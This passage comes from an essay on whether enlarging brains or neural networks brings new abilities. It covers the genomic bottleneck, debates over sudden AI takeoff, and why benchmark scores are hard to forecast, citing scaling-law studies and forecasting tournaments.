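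A design can still work when enlarged without gaining new abilities. A larger cortex will spread if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it uses, and sharper sight or faster learning could be benefit enough. Mumford and Sejnowski show that adding more of the same parts need not break a cortex or an artificial network. Kurzweil's argument requires this, but he claims much more.

### Would a doubled brain need a longer childhood?

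Claudius Gros, a physicist, uses scaling laws to argue that brains may have stopped growing because larger ones would take too long to train. If C is the computation needed for training and N is the number of parameters, then

C ∝ N²

Under Hoffmann's rule, data should grow in proportion to parameters, so doubling the number of parameters (N) quadruples the training compute (C). Gros assumes that an ordinary human brain takes 15 years to train, so one twice as large would need 60. In his earlier work on programs that play board games, performance was roughly proportional to size, which implies that the larger brain would eventually perform twice as well. But he expects its performance to stay low for most of the training, so its owner would lag behind other people for the first 40 or 50 years and might never have children.

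The conversion from computation to years is wrong. Synapses all work at once, so a brain with twice as many also does twice as much computation each second. Four times the computation would then take twice as long, or 30 years. Sejnowski likewise points out that on fully parallel hardware, the time a network needs for each example doesn't grow with its size.

Even 30 years is too long if the larger brain can do well without twice the experience. Hoffmann's rule gives the best way to use a fixed amount of computation, not the amount of data a larger network needs to beat a smaller one. With the 2024 constants, doubling a network from one to two billion parameters lowers its predicted loss from 2.53 to 2.45 on the same 20 billion tokens. By analogy, the doubled brain would already be slightly ahead at 15. But this analogy could also fail, because networks can get worse with size when data are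 very scarce, and a brain has very little experience per synapse.

Gros's claim about slow starts is true of some skills, such as the clock arithmetic in the grokking experiments. But a language model's average loss falls fastest early in training, and children learn to walk and talk in their first few years.

We can also check the square law against other species. The human cortex has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and a mouse matures in about six weeks. If learning time grew with the square of size, a human childhood would last more than 100,000 years. Even if learning time grew only in direct proportion to size, childhood would last about 130 years. Maturity depends on more than learning, and a mouse probably relies more on innate behaviour, but the gap is enormous. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees but don't take four times as long to grow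 up.

The scaling-law exponents may not apply to brains at all. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that they can vary with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data, unlike the constants of a physical law. A larger brain plausibly still benefits from a longer childhood, but we can't use the scaling laws to estimate how much longer.

Gros acknowledges that energy may have been the limit instead. According to Discover, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel made this case. An advantage of the energy explanation is that biologists can measure both the food an ape finds and the energy its brain uses.

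### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is too small to describe the brain's wiring connection by connection. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024) gives the genome's size as about 3.2 billion base pairs, and the brain's as about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each base pair can take four forms, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.4 billion bits. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing every synapse's target would take about 3.6 quadrillion bits, more than 500,000 times what the genome can hold.

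The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and a list of all their targets would need only about 60,000 bits. Its genome has 100 million base pairs, enough to hold that list thousands of times.

The genome cannot specify every connection in a large brain, a limit called the genomic bottleneck. The brain must instead grow by rules that apply in many places, with experience filling in much of the detail. This favors repeated circuits, which the genome needs to describe only once. Such repetition also helps explain how a few extra rounds of cell division could enlarge the cortex without new instructions for every neuron. Similarly, a short program can define an artificial network with billions of parameters and leave training to set them.

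The bottleneck supports Kurzweil's first premise, but it doesn't show that the cortex uses a single general learning rule. Compact instructions can also produce specialised behaviour. A spider's genome doesn't list every synapse, yet the spider builds a web without being taught. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who helped develop the bottleneck idea, used it to argue that animals depend heavily on innate structure and that AI researchers put too much weight on learning from data.

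In 2024 Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial networks. They trained a small network, which represented the genome, to generate the weights of a much larger one. The larger network did well on simple tasks before any training of its own. A small genome can thus pass on particular skills as well as an ability to learn.

### What more of the same may leave out

Jaeho Seol (2026), an independent researcher, argues against the comparison in *The Giant Hippocampus*. In Seol's view, enlarging one design gives it more capacity for what it already does but doesn't give it the functions of other designs. Areas of the cortex differ in structure. The first visual area, for instance, has a thick layer 4, which receives detailed input from the eye. A transformer, by contrast, uses the same type of block for words, pictures and sound.

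Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, because attention works much like retrieving a stored memory from a partial cue. On this view, a larger transformer is a larger memory for relations between things, but hearing, planning and choosing actions need other structures. The same objection applies to "mixture of experts" models, which send each token to only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The experts have different weights but the same design, so Seol regards them as clones.

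Seol's evidence about the cortex is good, but the conclusion about networks is too strong. Vision transformers did as well as convolutional networks once they had enough pictures, though they needed many more. The ferrets' auditory cortex learned to process sight, though less precisely than visual cortex does. Both cases suggest that the right structure makes learning easier and more accurate, not that a general design can't learn the function. Seol's claim about a limit on scaling is also hard to test, because Seol says the limit is not the point where larger models stop improving.

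The objection may still matter more for brains than for networks. A company can make up for a structure its network lacks by training it on more data, but a child can't read a trillion words. If new abilities required structures the existing cortex lacks, a person with twice as much of the same cortex might not live long enough to learn those abilities.

Mumford and Sejnowski don't think enlargement is enough either. Mumford expects general AI to need more separate modules, feedback from higher levels to lower ones, and perhaps something like a hippocampus. Sejnowski points to parts of the brain outside the cortex, such as the basal ganglia, which help animals learn from rewards.

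Evolution changed much besides brain size. Human neurons have more synapses than those of chimpanzees and mature more slowly. According to Scientific American's *The Invention of Childhood, or Why It Hurts to Have a Baby*, a human baby would have to spend about 20 months in the womb, instead of nine, to be born as mature as a gorilla. Human infants therefore do more of their early development among people who talk to them. Comparing humans with other apes doesn't isolate the effect of size, just as comparing two artificial networks wouldn't if they also differed in wiring, training time and training data.

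### From chimpanzees to sudden leaps in AI

Some writers nevertheless use the step from chimpanzee to human as evidence that AI could improve very suddenly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives one of the most careful versions of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He notes that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' but thinks most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, he reasons, so if a bigger brain alone had been enough, our ancestors would have become human much sooner.

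Yudkowsky then asks why the brain grew. A mutation might let the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should then shrink and leave the spare energy for other organs. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more valuable. He compares this to efficient lighting, which can lead people to use so much more light that their total spending rises.

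For AI, Yudkowsky infers that large gains in intelligence need not require exponentially more hardware. A program that improved its own algorithms might advance quickly on existing computers. He thinks added hardware alone might also start such a process, as adding enough uranium bricks to a pile starts a chain reaction, but he sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both expect leaps, but only Kurzweil attributes them mainly to quantity.

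The case of Alex, who learned to talk with one hemisphere, supports Yudkowsky's claim that brain size was not the only factor. But nobody has identified the better algorithm. Brains could also have grown because cooking and meat made energy easier to obtain, or because life in larger groups made thinking more useful. Either would have made a larger brain worthwhile even if its wiring had not improved.

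In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the general question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A sudden leap could occur if a program lacked only one crucial part, because adding it would take little effort and change a great deal. Bostrom also argued that human talents such as language need specialised circuits as well as general processing power. There might be other talents that no animal has had, and a machine with the right circuits could gain them.

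Brain damage offers some support for this. In adults, an injury to a small part of the left hemisphere can destroy much of a person's language while sparing other abilities. But Alex talked without a left hemisphere, so the specialised circuits can't depend entirely on one inherited piece of tissue. We don't know of any single missing part that would give a chimpanzee language.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that chimpanzees are a misleading starting point for predicting AI progress. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were better at science, tool design or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Once selection favoured these abilities in our ancestors, progress looked sudden. AI developers constantly aim for useful abilities, so they should find the simple improvements early and make steadier progress. Richard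 Ngo, who named this the changing selection pressures argument, quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

Tomasello and Herrmann's results from testing apes and toddlers fit this account fairly well, because chimpanzees fell behind mainly at learning from others, the ability that culture depends on most. However, writing and mathematics appeared long after the brain reached its modern size, so selection did not favour our ancestors for these skills. Useful abilities can therefore arise as by-products. The same could happen in a network, because training it to predict text does not directly train it to do arithmetic.

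A contributor to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* argues that such changes must have existed, because humans evolved, and that the important question is whether AI developers would overlook similar ones. The history of apes can't answer that question, because the answer depends on how thoroughly developers search.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) offers a different explanation of the human leap. Pope argues that brains improved smoothly, and that progress became sudden only when people could pass on much of what they learned. In most species, almost everything an animal learns dies with it. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if only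 a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

Pope thinks AI training has no equivalent store of wasted learning. Developers put most of their computation into one large network, rather than briefly training millions of networks, deleting them and keeping only a slightly better design. There is therefore no neglected source of progress that a small change could suddenly release.

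Human brains reached their modern size long before writing appeared, which supports Pope's emphasis on culture, as do the cases of explorers who starved where local people lived well. Brains grew gradually, but the complexity of stone tools did not, so ability may have grown less smoothly than Pope thinks. Culture also may not fully explain why children learn the odd-one-out task so much faster than chimpanzees. Pope's figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to count a brain's updates or compare an update with a generation of natural selection.

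Pope thinks sudden progress in AI could come from AI systems that do AI research, or from systems that seek out the training data they need. Human evolution is a poor guide to the first possibility, because our ancestors could not redesign their own brains.

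## Why is it hard to predict which abilities added capacity will bring?

AI's own record might be a better guide to its future than the history of apes. Average progress across many tests has been steady enough to extrapolate, but progress on individual tests has often surprised even the people who built the systems.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, bases its Capabilities Index on more than three dozen benchmarks (standard tests), using at least four scores for each model. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI puts the earlier rate, for models without this feature,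 at 6 points a year.

Epoch's straight-line fit to data from 1 September 2026 put the likely record for 12 November at 168, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. That is just below the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. Part of the difference may come from rescoring, because Epoch refits the index as it adds results and had just changed its method. The score of GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, rose from 166 to 169 between September and November although the model had not changed.

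Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was much less regular. In this test, a model plays turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard software. These three models scored about 155, 162 and 166 on Epoch's index, so an 11-point rise on the index accompanied a rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Nothing in the index indicated that scores on ARC-AGI-3 in particular would rise so much.

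Models with similar totals can also have quite different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower total but scores 167 for software engineering. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate a model's work on a freelance project at least as highly as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. All three are within five points of one another on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 there.

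We can't credit these gains to size alone. The index began rising faster at roughly the same time as reasoning models arrived and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to years of work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as intended). Developers also don't publish the sizes of these models. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models, suggested only that Fable 5 "could be larger" than Anthropic's earlier public models. It based this on a test of factual knowledge, on which larger models usually do better.

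In 2024, David Owen of Epoch tested how well average scores and individual task scores can be predicted, using models whose training computation he knew or could estimate. He fitted trends to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of models trained with ten times more computation. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Averaging helps because one task's early jump offsets another's late one. If the errors were independent, averaging 23 tasks would reduce an 18-point error to about 4 points, so some of the error seems to be shared across tasks.

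### From loss to test scores

Hoffmann's formula predicts a network's average loss, which can barely change when the network gains a new ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that the model can predict only by doing a sum. A model that guesses randomly among the ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on these tokens, while one that always does the sum correctly has a loss of 0. Learning arithmetic would then lower the overall loss by only 0.00023, which is too little to detect when the formula's predictions are often wrong by a percent or more.

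In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed loss in a simple, predictable way on 39 percent of them. On the others, scores jumped, changed direction, followed no clear trend, or got worse as the loss improved. Even measuring the loss on a different text could reverse which of two training collections looked better. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, but their models all shared one design and one mixture of training text.

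Multiple-choice tests further weaken the connection between training computation and scores. A second study led by Rylan Schaeffer, in 2024, traced how scores are calculated for five families of models on 12 such tests. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. It then compares only the listed options and counts the answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability. Each step weakened the connection to training computation.

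A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong one 0.25 gets the question right. A larger model might give them 0.35 and 0.40, and so get the question wrong despite having a lower loss on the correct answer. To predict the score, we would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change. Schaeffer's team found that these often rise along with the probability of the correct one, and suggested that scaling laws might be fitted to them too. Even then, strict scoring and differences between training runs would leave some uncertainty.

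### Scores that fall before they rise

In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, and chose 11 winners. In one winning task, the model must finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models have memorized the saying more thoroughly, so they are more likely to write "fonder".

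Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with five times more computation than any model in the contest. Scores still fell with size on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again, so a forecast based on the smaller models would have been wrong about the direction of change.

In 2023 Yuhui Zhang and colleagues explained a curve of this kind for questions that contain "not", such as which of two animals is not a mammal. A model needs to know the facts and also to notice the "not". Let q be the chance that it would answer the ordinary question correctly, and r the chance that it takes the "not" into account. If these are independent and there are two options, then

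score = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

The second term accounts for cases where a model gets the right answer because it gets the facts wrong and also overlooks the "not". The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern Zhang's team found, in which knowledge grows steadily and understanding of "not" develops late.

| Model | Knows the facts (q) | Notices "not" (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
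| Medium | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Both component skills improve or stay level throughout, yet the score more than halves before it recovers. Testing the two skills separately would make the curve much easier to predict, but researchers would first have to identify them. Children's speech can follow a similar course. Many say "went", then "goed" once they have learned the past-tense rule, and then "went" again.

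### Abilities that a first test missed

A low score may also result from how someone tested the model. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7 percent of them. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7 percent. The model's parameters were the same both times, so it already had the ability when it got the lower score.

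In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much networks gain from methods that developers apply after the main training, including better prompts, tools and further training on a task. Most of the methods they could assess raised scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The methods usually cost less than 1 percent of what the original training did. A forecast based only on the size of future networks would therefore miss much of what people can get out of them.

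In a more recent example, GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same total as Claude Opus 5 on Epoch's index, but it scored low enough on the ARC-AGI-3 games to puzzle its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to memory. OpenAI's engineers changed the software to keep the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the record when it became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

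A company has a reason to prefer a more favorable test of its own product, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested Astra both ways.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses | Software that preserves its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |

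These scores all come from one trained model. Someone who had predicted its design, size and training perfectly could still have misjudged its score by 60 points. The change added capacity of a kind, since the system could retain more of its own reasoning, but no parameters. Biologists have a similar difficulty with animals. Cats, for example, did worse at the cylinder task because the cylinder was small.

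### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Even with a perfect testing method, researchers have to decide which abilities to test for. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this is a particular problem for language models, because these models accept any text as input. Developers can't list everything a user might ask for, so some abilities remain unknown until somebody tries them.

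While Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the pieces. ARC Prize had set out to test whether a model could win, and noticed the shorthand only when it examined how Astra played. Nobody had forecast whether a model would invent such a shorthand.

The tests chosen also leave out many known abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models with a benchmark in mind. They instead gave models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, earned 65 percent of the marks on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models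 met the standard for an employee, although two of them had the highest totals on Epoch's index.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Neither this fast progress nor the slow progress on office work could be predicted from the index.

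### Predicting from smaller models

Researchers have developed several ways to detect an ability before it shows up in ordinary tests. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed one that uses fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on examples of the task. A model that can only guess when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after fine-tuning. With more training examples, smaller models can do this. Snell's team measured how the model size needed to beat chance changed with the number of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it to the case without fine-tuning to predict when an ordinary model would begin to succeed.

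They checked the method on four tests where larger models had already passed the threshold. In some cases it worked for models trained with up to four times more computation than those they had fine-tuned. Under Hoffmann's rule, that means only twice as many parameters, which is about the increase in cortical neurons from chimpanzee to human, but Kurzweil wants to predict what happens after an increase of a thousandfold or more. The method also needs a few thousand examples of the ability in question, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has described.

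Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) avoided training any models. They collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard tests and found that three numbers per model were enough to describe almost all the variation between them. Within a family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Scores on a harder task then followed an S-shaped curve:

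score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃))

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three numbers for a model, and the other letters are constants fitted to weaker models. The curve is nearly flat at first and then steep, so performance on a task can appear to jump while the numbers behind it rise smoothly. The fitted curve predicted fairly well how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require many steps of tool use. But the constants come from existing models, and a new training method could change how the three numbers relate to task performance.

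Forecasts of this type have had some success when checked against later results. In February 2025, when no system had solved much above 65 percent of a well-known set of programming problems, Govind Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and general ratings to predict that the best system would solve 87 percent by the start of 2026. The best published result by then was about 81 percent.

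If an ability seems absent, it may also help to look for very rare successes. A model that solves a problem once in 3,000 attempts will almost always score zero on an ordinary test. Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore had models attempt each problem until they had succeeded a set number of times, then divided the successes by the attempts. The success rates of small models followed a regular curve. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they used this curve to predict how it would do on programming problems, and the prediction came within 0.05 percent of the result.

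OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-4 in 2023. If p is the success rate on a problem and C is the training computation, the average over problems follows

−ln p = A / Cᵏ

where A and k are constants. As with ten-step answers that are marked right or wrong, the early gains are too small to show up on an ordinary test. But if researchers measure them precisely enough, they can use them to predict the rest of the curve.

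OpenAI's engineers forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The forecasts were close for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The engineers could include only problems that every smaller model had solved at least once, and a small model whose true success rate on a problem is zero will not solve it however many attempts it gets.

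| Method | How far ahead it has reached | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in scores | 10 times more computation | 6 points for an average, 18 for a single task |
| Fine-tuning smaller models | Up to 4 times more computation | Accurate in some cases on four tests |
| Trends across public models | About a year | 6 points on one programming test |
| Counting rare successes | About 1,000 times more computation | Small for most groups of programming problems |

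The last method can predict much further ahead than the others, but it has had its best results on programming problems, where a computer can check thousands of attempts automatically. It would be much harder to use for tasks such as planning a research project. All four methods also depend on the larger model being trained in much the same way as the smaller ones, which hasn't been true of the leading models since 2024.

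### The record of human forecasters

Human forecasters might do better than formulas because they can take new methods into account, but they have still underestimated some gains. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests for June 2022. The best score on a set of competition mathematics problems was then about 7 percent. The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent, and the result was 50.3 percent. On exam questions in 57 subjects, they predicted 57 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

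The mathematics result came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Google had Minerva write out its reasoning and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. The forecasters would have had to predict both PaLM's size and these additional methods.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions. One question was when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3 percent, and the specialists at 8.6 percent.

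The institute has since set up a larger panel of experts. In 2026 it reported that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters have fairly consistently guessed too low, at least on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Knowing this is of limited use for predicting abilities, because a forecaster can raise every estimate without learning which test scores will rise next.

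The panel's longer-range forecasts are not necessarily too cautious. In mid-2026, its median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it does so before 2100. The superforecasters said 2047. It is too early to score these predictions, and Hong's results suggest that a model can do well on benchmarks long before it can do somebody's job.

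### What could an observer of early apes have predicted?

Among primates, larger brains go with faster learning and more self-control. Suppose an observer had studied the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees some seven million years ago and knew that one line of descendants would have brains about three times as large. The observer could have correctly predicted that these descendants would learn quickly and remember a lot. But the trend gives no reason to expect grammar, and an observer who relied on brain size alone might have expected more from elephants and whales than from humans.

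The observer could also have looked for rare successes. Apes then may have combined calls in pairs, as bonobos do now. We can recognise such pairs as a possible first step towards sentences because we know what a sentence is. Without that knowledge, the observer would have seen them as one more detail of animal behaviour, like grooming, nest-building or food sharing, and most such details never led to anything like language.

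The upbringing of Kanzi, a bonobo, was roughly equivalent to fine-tuning. Living for years among people who spoke to him brought out an understanding of spoken requests that no wild bonobo had shown. An observer seven million years ago couldn't have revealed this hidden ability the same way, because nobody yet had a language to teach.

Knowing more about the brain would not have solved the problem either. By 300,000 years ago, people had brains of about modern size and could presumably have learned to read, as children from every living society can. Even if a second observer had been able to examine their brains directly, an observer who had never seen writing would not have thought to give them a reading test.
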